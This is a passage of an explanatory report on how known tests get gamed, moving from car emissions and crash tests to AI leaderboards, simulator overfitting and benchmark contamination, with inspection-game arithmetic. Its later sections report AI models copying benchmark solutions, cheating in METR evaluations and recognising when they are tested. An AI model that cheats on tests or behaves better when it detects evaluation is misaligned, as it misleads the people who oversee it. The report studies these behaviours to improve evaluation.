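Regulators have had to decide when a changed product needs a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the software changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what risks the changes pose. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that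 the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Planning changes in advance makes frequent updates practical and requires a developer to choose the tests before seeing the results. But a developer may misjudge which changes are important. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. A rule that required a new test only after changes expected to have a large effect would not have required one for this update. Both rules also apply to one company's product at a time, but a change to one agent can affect the whole population.

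A platform could instead run a short, fixed set of tests after every change to an agent, and repeat the full simulation if the results change by more than chance would explain. Kaplan measures chance variation by comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The tests should report each type of behaviour separately, because in his preliminary run two of the seven types clearly shifted while the overall score did not. Rare failures need many trials, with about 4,000 independent answers from each version needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%.

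None of this works if the platform doesn't know that an agent has changed. The platform could require every operator to use a fixed, dated version of its model and to report changes to instructions, memory and tools. But operators can use a version only while its supplier offers it. In 2023, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. The platform could also have all operators install their updates on the same day each month, so that it would test one new population a month instead of one after each update. Urgent security fixes could not wait for that date, so the platform would have to rely on the short tests for those.

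## What did car makers do when they knew the test?

If a platform repeats the same tests after every update, agent developers have time to learn what is in them. Car makers have been able to do this for decades, because regulators publish their laboratory tests in full, down to the speed at each second. Many responded by designing to the test, which means improving a product's test results more than its performance in use.

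A few car makers built cars that detected the test and behaved differently during it. Many more optimised their cars for the tested conditions, which was usually lawful. An optimised car behaves the same way whenever conditions are the same, but its maker has designed it to do best in the conditions the test covers. For example, a gearbox tuned for gentle acceleration saves fuel on a gentle drive as well as in a gentle test, whereas software that detects a laboratory gives drivers no benefit. Engineers can sometimes tell the two kinds of car apart by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the result, such as turning the steering wheel during the test. An optimised car will give nearly the same result, while a car that detects the test may emit several times as much pollution.

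### The old European laboratory test

Until 2017, the EU measured the emissions of new car models with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The pattern had four identical slow town sections, then a faster one that briefly reached 120 km/h. The average speed was only about 34 km/h, acceleration was gentle, and the laboratory was warm.

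The rules also let makers pump up the tyres, fully charge the battery, tape over gaps in the bodywork when measuring air resistance, and declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) value up to 4% below the measured one. Small savings like these multiply, so five of 3% each would lower the official figure by about 14% (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the effect for years. It measures

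gap = (real CO2 emissions − official CO2 emissions) / official CO2 emissions

A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so the percentage gap is the same for both. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) used data on about 1.1 million cars in eight countries and found that the gap grew from about 9% for 2001 cars to 42% for 2016 cars. The next edition put it at 39% for 2017, the first year in a long time without an increase. Official emissions had fallen by 30% since 2001, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With a gap of 9% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, real emissions fell by only 11%, from about 185 to 165 grams.

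The size of the gap depends on whose cars are in the data. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports a gap of 4% for 2001 and about 37% for 2016. Its long series comes from German drivers who record their fuel use on a website. The series largely leaves out company cars, so it probably understates the gap. Both series rise by 33 percentage points.

A gap alone doesn't prove gaming, because no laboratory test includes side winds, rain and hills. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, estimated that the test procedure's margins contributed 10% to 20% when the whole gap was about 40%. But wind and hills can't explain why the gap grew, since they were there in 2001 too. Some of the growth may have come from real improvements that the test favoured. For example, an engine that switches off when the car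 stops saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway.

### Who gains from a flattering fuel figure?

In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, based on laboratory tests, which gave makers a financial reason to lower their test results. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, documented large increases in gaming of the tests and simulated its effects on the car market. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained on balance from the gaming, even when they believed the official figures.

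Suppose that meeting the limit honestly would add €500 to the price of a car, and gaming the test adds €100. If competition forces makers to pass on the saving, buyers pay €400 less. A buyer who believes the official figure will spend more on fuel than she expected, but the false figure leaves her worse off only if she would otherwise have chosen a different car. If one buyer in ten makes a choice that leaves her €400 worse off, the average loss is €40. These figures are invented, but Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that for many of the assumptions the economists tried, the loss from distorted choices was also about a tenth of the gain from lower prices.

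The losers are the people harmed by emissions that the limit was supposed to prevent. The limit also puts pressure on honest makers, because it roughly triples what a firm gains by being the only one to game. These results come from market simulations, so they depend on how fully makers pass on their savings. If the results are right, buyers have little reason to complain about gaming, and regulators can't rely on them to expose it.

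### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs but don't add to a driver's fuel bill. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the ICCT drove three diesel cars in California with portable measuring equipment on board. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on rollers in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor the routes could explain the Volkswagen results.

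American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted to using illegal software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published pattern. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it weakened them, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

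Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in 2025 and sentenced two to prison, but the verdict is not final. The last of five major fraud trials opened in November 2026, and prosecutors count more than nine million affected vehicles (Rhein-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, 2026).

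Regulators could not have found the problem by repeating the laboratory test, because the cars passed it. A university team found it by testing three cars outside the laboratory.

### Where an English court drew the line

Recognising a test can be hard to distinguish from optimising for it. The English High Court had to distinguish the two in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants against makers of diesel cars. European rules prohibit "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test. According to the court's summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), such a device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the controls work better when it does. The claimants could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road, where both sides accepted that the cars didn't have to meet the laboratory limits.

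Under this definition, the judge found unlawful devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a ruling on the next stage of the case, describes how they worked. The Mercedes device controlled the engine's coolant temperature. It operated at the air temperatures, oil temperatures and air pressures found in the NEDC, and a timer let it run for slightly longer than the test. The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main fuel injection in two when seven measurements had values that occurred together in the most demanding part of the test. In a road test it ran for one second. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but the judge still classed it as a device that recognised the test. A device can therefore recognise a test using a timer and a few temperature limits, without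 checking the steering wheel as Volkswagen's software did.

The judge also set out what she would have found under a broader definition, and the claimants' lawyers calculate that 12 of the 20 vehicles would then have contained unlawful devices. The share of offending cars therefore rises from 15% to 60% depending on where the law draws the line between recognition and optimisation. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that the judgment departs from rulings of the EU's highest court, so devices that are unlawful in the EU may be lawful in England and Wales.

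Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October 2026. They can still apply to the Court of Appeal, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says they will. Constable allowed a trial on damages against Mercedes alone. Mercedes argues that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

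### The replacement tests

In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It is also a laboratory test with a fixed speed pattern, but it lasts 30 minutes, reaches about 131 km/h and leaves less room for favourable preparation. For NOx and fine particles, the EU added a test on public roads, using portable equipment like the West Virginia team's. Traffic makes every trip different, so software can't recognise the road test from a known speed pattern. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but the EU later tightened this. Makers can still optimise for the road test's set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style.

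The gap between official and real CO2 emissions depended heavily on the laboratory test. In 2018, when makers sold cars under both the old and new procedures, the ICCT found a gap of 33% under the old one and 8% under the new one. The gap then began to grow again. From 2018 to 2022, official emissions fell by 7.3% but real emissions fell by only 2.3%, so about two thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

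Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance driven. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also test cars already in use to check their official CO2 values. Díaz and colleagues analysed the meter data for nearly 8 million cars. Combustion cars in the table include hybrids that drivers can't plug in.

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
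|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The figures for 2023 are the least certain because they cover only 13% of that year's combustion cars. Díaz and colleagues weighted each type of car by its sales. Without that weighting, the gap for combustion cars would have been between 22% and 23%. Drivers' own records show a smaller gap, of 11% to 12%, but it also grew over these years.

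### A test with the wrong driver in it

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Its official emissions therefore depend on an assumption about how much its owner drives on electricity. In simplified form,

official emissions = *u* × *E* + (1 − *u*) × *F*

where *u* is the assumed share of distance driven mainly on the battery, *E* is emissions in that mode and *F* is emissions once the battery is low. Suppose *E* is 0 and *F* is 150 grams per kilometre. If *u* is 80%, the official figure is 30 grams. If owners really drive 30% of the distance on the battery, they emit 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much.

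The most recent data are for cars registered in 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that average emissions on the road rose from 138 grams a year earlier to 145, while the official test figure fell from 28 to 24. Plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than conventional cars. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport and stricter rules, but the data come from the European Environment Agency's records of 220,000 plug-in hybrids. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* reports real emissions three to five times the official values in about a million cars from 2021 to 2023, mainly because owners drove so little on electricity.

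These cars can do well in the test without recognising it, because the formula simulates a user who charges the car much more often than real owners do. The formula also assumes a larger *u* for a car with a longer electric range, so a maker can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if the owner rarely charges it. The EU planned to correct *u* in 2025 and 2027, and car makers are lobbying to cancel the second correction.

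Díaz and colleagues recommend that the EU also lower a maker's CO2 target when its gap grows. Suppose the target is 100 grams and the maker's gap rises from 18% to 21%. Cars that just met the target would then emit 121 grams on the road instead of 118. Lowering the target to 97.5 grams (100 × 118/121) would cancel the increase, so the maker would gain nothing by widening the gap.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

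Crash tests show that designing to a test can also save lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced its small-overlap test in 2012. In this test, the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as it might hit a tree or a pole. Such a crash can miss the car's main energy-absorbing structures. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three earned a rating of good or acceptable, the top two ratings.

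Makers strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common, but some makers reinforced only the side they knew the IIHS would test. In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings for driver protection and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for passenger protection. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor. Its passenger door came open, and the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger side than into the driver's side.

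Strengthening only the driver's side of a car still protects many people. Suppose there are 100 small-overlap crashes on each side, only the person on the struck side is in serious danger, and a quarter of cars carry a front passenger. Then 100 drivers and 25 passengers are in serious danger, and the improvement protects the drivers, who make up 80% of the total.

The IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and soon required it for its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. They were different models from the seven SUVs, so the two sets of results don't measure how much designs had changed. The RAV4 is a more direct comparison. The version Toyota redesigned for 2019 earned a good passenger-side rating.

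Ratings in the IIHS's older tests also predict who survives real crashes. Drivers of cars rated good in its moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated good in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a crash that struck the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor. The IIHS was evaluating its own tests. Careful drivers may also choose cars with better ratings, which would exaggerate these differences, although the side-impact study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Differences this large are also hard to attribute entirely to who buys the cars. Risk compensation is less likely than with better brakes, since drivers don't notice a stronger frame.

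### What decides the balance

The effect of a known test depends on how closely it resembles use and how cheaply a maker can improve the test result alone. A simple model combines the two:

real improvement = *r* × (*G* − *T*)

*G* is the improvement in the test result that the maker needs. *T* is the part of *G* that the maker can get from changes that affect only the test and cost less than real improvements. *r* is the share of a real improvement under test conditions that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose a maker must cut its official emissions by 10 grams and can get 6 of those grams from tyre pressure and tape. The other 4 must come from real improvements. If half of that cut carries over to ordinary use, emissions on the road fall by 2 grams.

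With Volkswagen's software, *T* was as large as *G*. Once written, the software cost almost nothing to install in another car, while full emission control on the road would have cost money in every car. A steel frame can't become stronger only when it is in a laboratory, so *T* is close to zero for the part of the car that hits the barrier. Makers could save money only on parts the test didn't touch, which made *r* less than 1.

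An AI agent is more like the engine software than the frame, because some language models can detect when they are being tested, and a behaviour that appears only in a simulator is easy to copy to a million agents. In a simulated market of shopping agents, a developer could raise *r* by basing the orders on real ones and including the delays and errors of a real shop. The developer could reduce *T* by scoring agents on results that are hard to produce without doing the job, such as whether the customer received what she ordered at the agreed price, instead of on the number of purchases completed.

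## Do AI developers tune their systems to the test?

Car makers deliberately designed cars to do well in laboratory tests. AI developers can also target a test deliberately, by publishing only the version that scores best. But training can fit a system to a test's peculiarities unintentionally, and some models exploit loopholes in tests.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on two million of these comparisons for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that a few companies had tested many private variants of their models and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for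 images.

As with trading strategies, the highest of many scores is partly luck. For *N* equally good variants,

expected overstatement = c(*N*) × *s*

where *s* is the standard error of each score and c(*N*) is about 0.6 for 2 variants, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error imply that *s* was about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

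In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. This is correct, but a company that publishes the higher score is exploiting chance. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. It calculates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as people continue to vote. If the first 3,000 votes were 11 points too favourable, another 27,000 would reduce the error to about 1 point. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested larger gains, but they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena also objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

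Collecting new votes removes luck from a model's score, but not the effect of fitting the model to voters' tastes. LMArena considers it a good thing that the site helps companies find their best model, and it is, provided that customers get the same model. But the Llama 4 model that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, and the programmer Simon Willison describes the scandal that followed. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, so the rule evidently failed in this case.

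Companies can also train on the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training material. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not improve. Arena questions come from real people, though, so the training may still have improved the answers people get. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the results are weak evidence of how people would vote. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

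### How training picks up a simulator's errors

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace where a company run by AI agents sets prices, orders stock and buys advertising. The paper describes "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn patterns that hold in a simulator but not in the real market, and stresses that an agent can overfit without looking for a loophole.

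In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, the simulator scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. For any action,

simulated score = real value + simulator's error

Training responds only to the total score. An incompetent agent can raise that score a lot by doing its job better. Once it does the job well, a larger share of the remaining gains is likely to come from actions that the simulator overrates.

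A discount in MiniCorp shows the danger. When Zeng and colleagues cut a product's price by 20% for four weeks, its sales rose by 71%. Sales then stayed 31% above normal for four weeks and 11% above normal for six more, because the simulated search engine favours products that have sold well recently. Suppose the product normally sells 100 units a week at $20 and costs the company $14 per unit. During the discount, the profit per unit falls from $6 to $2, and the company earns $1,032 less than usual. The 190 extra units it sells afterwards bring in $1,140 in profit, so the discount is profitable overall and training will reward it. If the lasting effect were half as large in the real market, the discount would lose $462.

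Zeng and colleagues check their simulator mainly by comparing the direction, timing and pattern of its responses with published studies. This is a sensible way to find missing mechanisms, but it might not catch this error, because the discount raises later sales in both markets and whether it makes money depends only on the size of the effect.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated customers may agree with an agent's mistakes, so an agent can learn to win their approval without completing the task.

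*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows that training with one simulated customer can make an agent worse with another. It trained a customer-service agent twice with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, once with very predictable replies and once with more varied ones. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher scores in training. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the agent trained on varied replies eventually overtook it. The first agent's score with DeepSeek stayed high throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have kept training while the agent got worse with other customers.

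### Trained with simulated users, tested with people

The *LOGIGEN* experiment involved no real customers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to play a person, the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two other language models judged the conversations.

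Then 283 people worked on a writing task with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, followed by the people's preferences.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
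| Second fine-tuned user, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People who preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people did not clearly prefer it to the untrained assistant. The 95% range for their preference was 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small gain is possible. The role-playing user also gave a second trained assistant almost the same score as the first, although people who compared the two directly preferred the second 57.3% of the time.

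Testing with a second simulator would have given some warning, but not enough. The assistant trained with the role-playing user still gained about 12 points with the fine-tuned users. This may be partly because the same two judges scored the conversations in training and in these tests, so the assistant could have learned their preferences. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations. On that benchmark, the assistant beat its untrained version 55.4% of the time, which is closer to what people thought of it.

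Using a larger and more capable role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. These results come from small assistants, and the human test covered only writing, where the best answer depends on the person asking. The two trained assistants did about equally well on the mathematics and coding questions in WildBench, so the choice of simulated user may matter less for tasks with a correct answer.

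### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data, which can also happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of tests. The human-written solutions are public too, so they can end up in the data that companies collect for training.

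OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This proves that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and at least 59.4% had serious faults. Most often, the tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks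 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case, according to its written reasoning, it recalled the missing detail from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found faults in 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and human engineers found them in 34.1%. Some of these faults make a task easier, because the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The other faults should make about a quarter of the tasks very hard to pass honestly, which would limit an honest score to about 76%, but the best model scored 80.3%.

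That is suspicious but not proof, because a model may guess a missing detail correctly. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed only 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, so an honest score could be as high as 85%.

Faulty tests also can't explain why the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, since the faults were there from the start. Either the models became better at programming, or more of them had access to the answers.

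### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Some models copied existing solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks during the test instead of working them out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings for this reason.

A study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, suggests how much copying raised a model's score. According to a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer in 63% of the tasks it passed. Those tasks made up about 55 points of its score, but when Cursor cut off access to the answers, the score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without copying. Cheating on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model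 can't do it.

This makes cheating hard to score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

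| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four, fails two and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a time horizon below 16 hours, while counting it as success gives 80% and a time horizon above 16 hours. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives 67%, but from only six tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR lost data from some of its most informative tasks when it excluded cheating attempts. METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust.

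The developer of a simulated market faces the same choice when an agent earns its profit through a flaw in the payment system. The developer can count the profit, which rewards exploiting the flaw, or count it as a failure, which may hide what the agent could do by legitimate means. Reporting both results at least shows how much the choice affects the outcome.

Some models also recognise tests. While solving a SWE-bench task, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check its work. Recognising a test of skill does no harm, because the model should perform as well as it can anyway. But if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test of honesty, the simulated market will look safer than the real one. Developers can search a model's reasoning for such remarks, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

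### Separating real improvement from tuning

Much of what a system learns for a test can also help with new tasks. In *LOGIGEN*, training on computer-generated customer-service tasks raised one model's score from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-bench, a separate benchmark that succeeded τ-bench. The model had not trained on these tasks, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, and the result is good evidence of transfer to new tasks. But the training tasks covered the benchmark's three fields of retail, travel and telecoms. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in both training and testing, so the result is not good evidence of transfer to new customers.

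*MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents on simulated customers played by nine user models that none of the agents had trained with. Agents trained with a simulator built to imitate human behaviour did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. In Suh and colleagues' study, real people also found that the assistant improved after training with the fine-tuned user. Gains from simulated training can therefore be real, but the training score doesn't measure how much of a gain will last.

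A developer can estimate the lasting part by changing the test and comparing the gains:

share that transfers = gain in the changed test / gain in the original test

With the second fine-tuned user, the share was about 60% (11.9 / 20.0) for Suh and colleagues' assistant trained with the role-playing user and about 100% (21.7 / 21.6) for the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

Changing one part of the test at a time also helps locate the problem. If the gain disappears with a new judge, the system has probably learned what the old judge scores highly. If it disappears with a new simulated customer, training has fitted the agent to the old one. A drop in scores on newly written tasks of equal difficulty points to contamination, and a drop when the developer blocks access to the answers points to cheating.

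Even a gain that persists through all these changes may not matter to customers, so the developer still needs a comparison with people that is large enough to detect the expected improvement. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, which gave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many choices.

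## Do secret, random and changing tests prevent designing to the test?

A developer has to know what a test contains to tune an agent to it. Testers can withhold that knowledge in three ways. Secrecy hides the content, for example by keeping the simulated customers' orders on the tester's own computers. With randomisation, nobody knows which scenarios the tester will draw, even if every possible scenario is public. Rotation replaces the content regularly, so whatever developers learn soon goes out of date.

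Keeping a test secret works only until the test leaks, and choosing scenarios at random fails when the tester draws too few. Suppose a developer has tuned an agent for 45 of 50 published scenarios, and the agent fails the other five. If the tester draws five scenarios at random, there is a 58% chance that none of them is one the agent fails, compared with 7% if the tester draws 20.

Replacing the test regularly works by making it unprofitable to tune agents to it. If tuning costs €600,000 and brings in €100,000 of extra profit for each month the test stays in use, it pays only when the test lasts more than six months. Replacing the test every three months removes the incentive. But each new version must be as hard as the last, or testers can't compare this quarter's agents with last quarter's.

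### How often does an inspector have to look?

Game theorists study random checks with a model called the inspection game. A firm saves *c* on each unit by cheating and pays a penalty *F* if an inspector catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the firm complies when

*pF* ≥ *c*

With *c* = €200 and *F* = €5,000, *p* must be at least 4%. When a firm installs the same software in every car, one well-chosen test can expose all of them, so *p* is the chance that anyone examines the model properly, and the share of cars inspected hardly matters.

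A cap on penalties raises the *p* needed to deter cheating. With a maximum fine of €2,000, *p* must be at least 10%, but if the maximum is €150, no amount of inspection is enough, because paying the fine every time would still cost less than complying. Bankruptcy has the same effect. A start-up with €1 million in assets that sells 10,000 units saves €2 million by cheating but can't lose more than its assets.

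Inspections also make mistakes. Let *s* be the share of units inspected, *d* the chance that an inspection catches a cheat, and *f* the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest firm. The condition becomes

*s*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *c*

If inspections catch half of all cheating firms and never fine an honest one, *s* must be 8%. If they also fine 10% of honest firms, *s* must be 10%, because a firm gains less by complying when it might be fined anyway.

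The inspector has incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs €100 and catching a cheat is worth €1,000 to the inspector. If every firm complies, inspecting wastes money, so the inspector stops and firms start to cheat. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to check 4% of units and firms to cheat on 10%, because when 10% of units are cheats, the average inspection earns back exactly its €100 cost. Doubling the fine would halve the inspections and leave cheating at 10%. To eliminate cheating, the inspector has to commit to checking slightly more than 4% of units, even after years of finding nothing. A platform that tests agents should therefore fix its testing budget in advance.

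Unpredictability can be a mistake when the budget is too small to deter violations of every rule. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, cite a 2006 paper by Lazear, who found that when people respond little to penalties, an inspector can gain by announcing what he will check. Suppose firms comply with a rule only if the chance of detection is at least 4%, but the inspector's budget allows only a 2% chance for each of 100 rules. Random checks on all 100 deter nobody. If he announces that he will check only 50 of them, at 4% each, firms will comply with those 50.

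### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

A test's answers can leak gradually even if the organiser keeps them secret, because every score contains some information about them. Participants use this information, often without meaning to, when they base their next submission on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of held-out data.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. A participant can change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn every answer in about 1,000 submissions. If the organiser rounds scores to whole percentages, a single change no longer shows. But the participant can instead submit 500 sets of random answers, which will mostly score between 47% and 53%, discard the sets that score exactly 50%, reverse every answer in the sets that score lower, and take a majority vote on each question.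 The resulting answers should score about 73% on the hidden test but still 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, criticise rounding and limits on resubmission as poorly understood rules of thumb. They propose a leaderboard that displays a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 5 points and a first score of 50%, fewer than one in 1,000 random submissions would change the display, so the participant in the example would learn almost nothing. However, the leaderboard would also hide a real improvement from 80% to 83%.

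Blum and Hardt prove that the score the Ladder displays stays close to the true quality of each team's best submission, even if the team bases every submission on all the earlier feedback. Other researchers had shown that methods of this kind could not achieve a very similar goal. The Ladder avoids this limit because it only has to score the best submission so far accurately. It also withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

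The guarantee weakens when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, leaving out slower-growing factors, the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to

*M* / ε³

where *M* is the number of accounts and ε is the error the organiser will accept. Halving the error takes eight times as many questions. A company with 27 accounts, as many as the private variants Meta had on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard, would require 27 times as many questions as a company with one. With the same questions, the possible error would be three times as large.

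A more direct check is to build a new version of an old test by the same procedure and run the same models on both. Scores may be lower on the new version because the models overfitted to the old one or because the new questions are harder. A model whose training ended before the original test existed can't have learned from it, so its drop measures the difference in difficulty. If such models lose 6 points and newer ones lose 10, overfitting accounts for about 4 of those 10, provided harder questions affect both groups equally.

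A fresh version of a test may well reveal little overfitting, because most developers are trying to build a better model, not to extract the answers. The best score still benefits from some luck. On a test with 10,000 questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 1.3 points too high. With 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the excess would be nearly 6 points. Both figures overestimate the effect of luck, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes their scores differ less by chance. They also leave out contamination, which can add much more.

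### Who checks a private benchmark?

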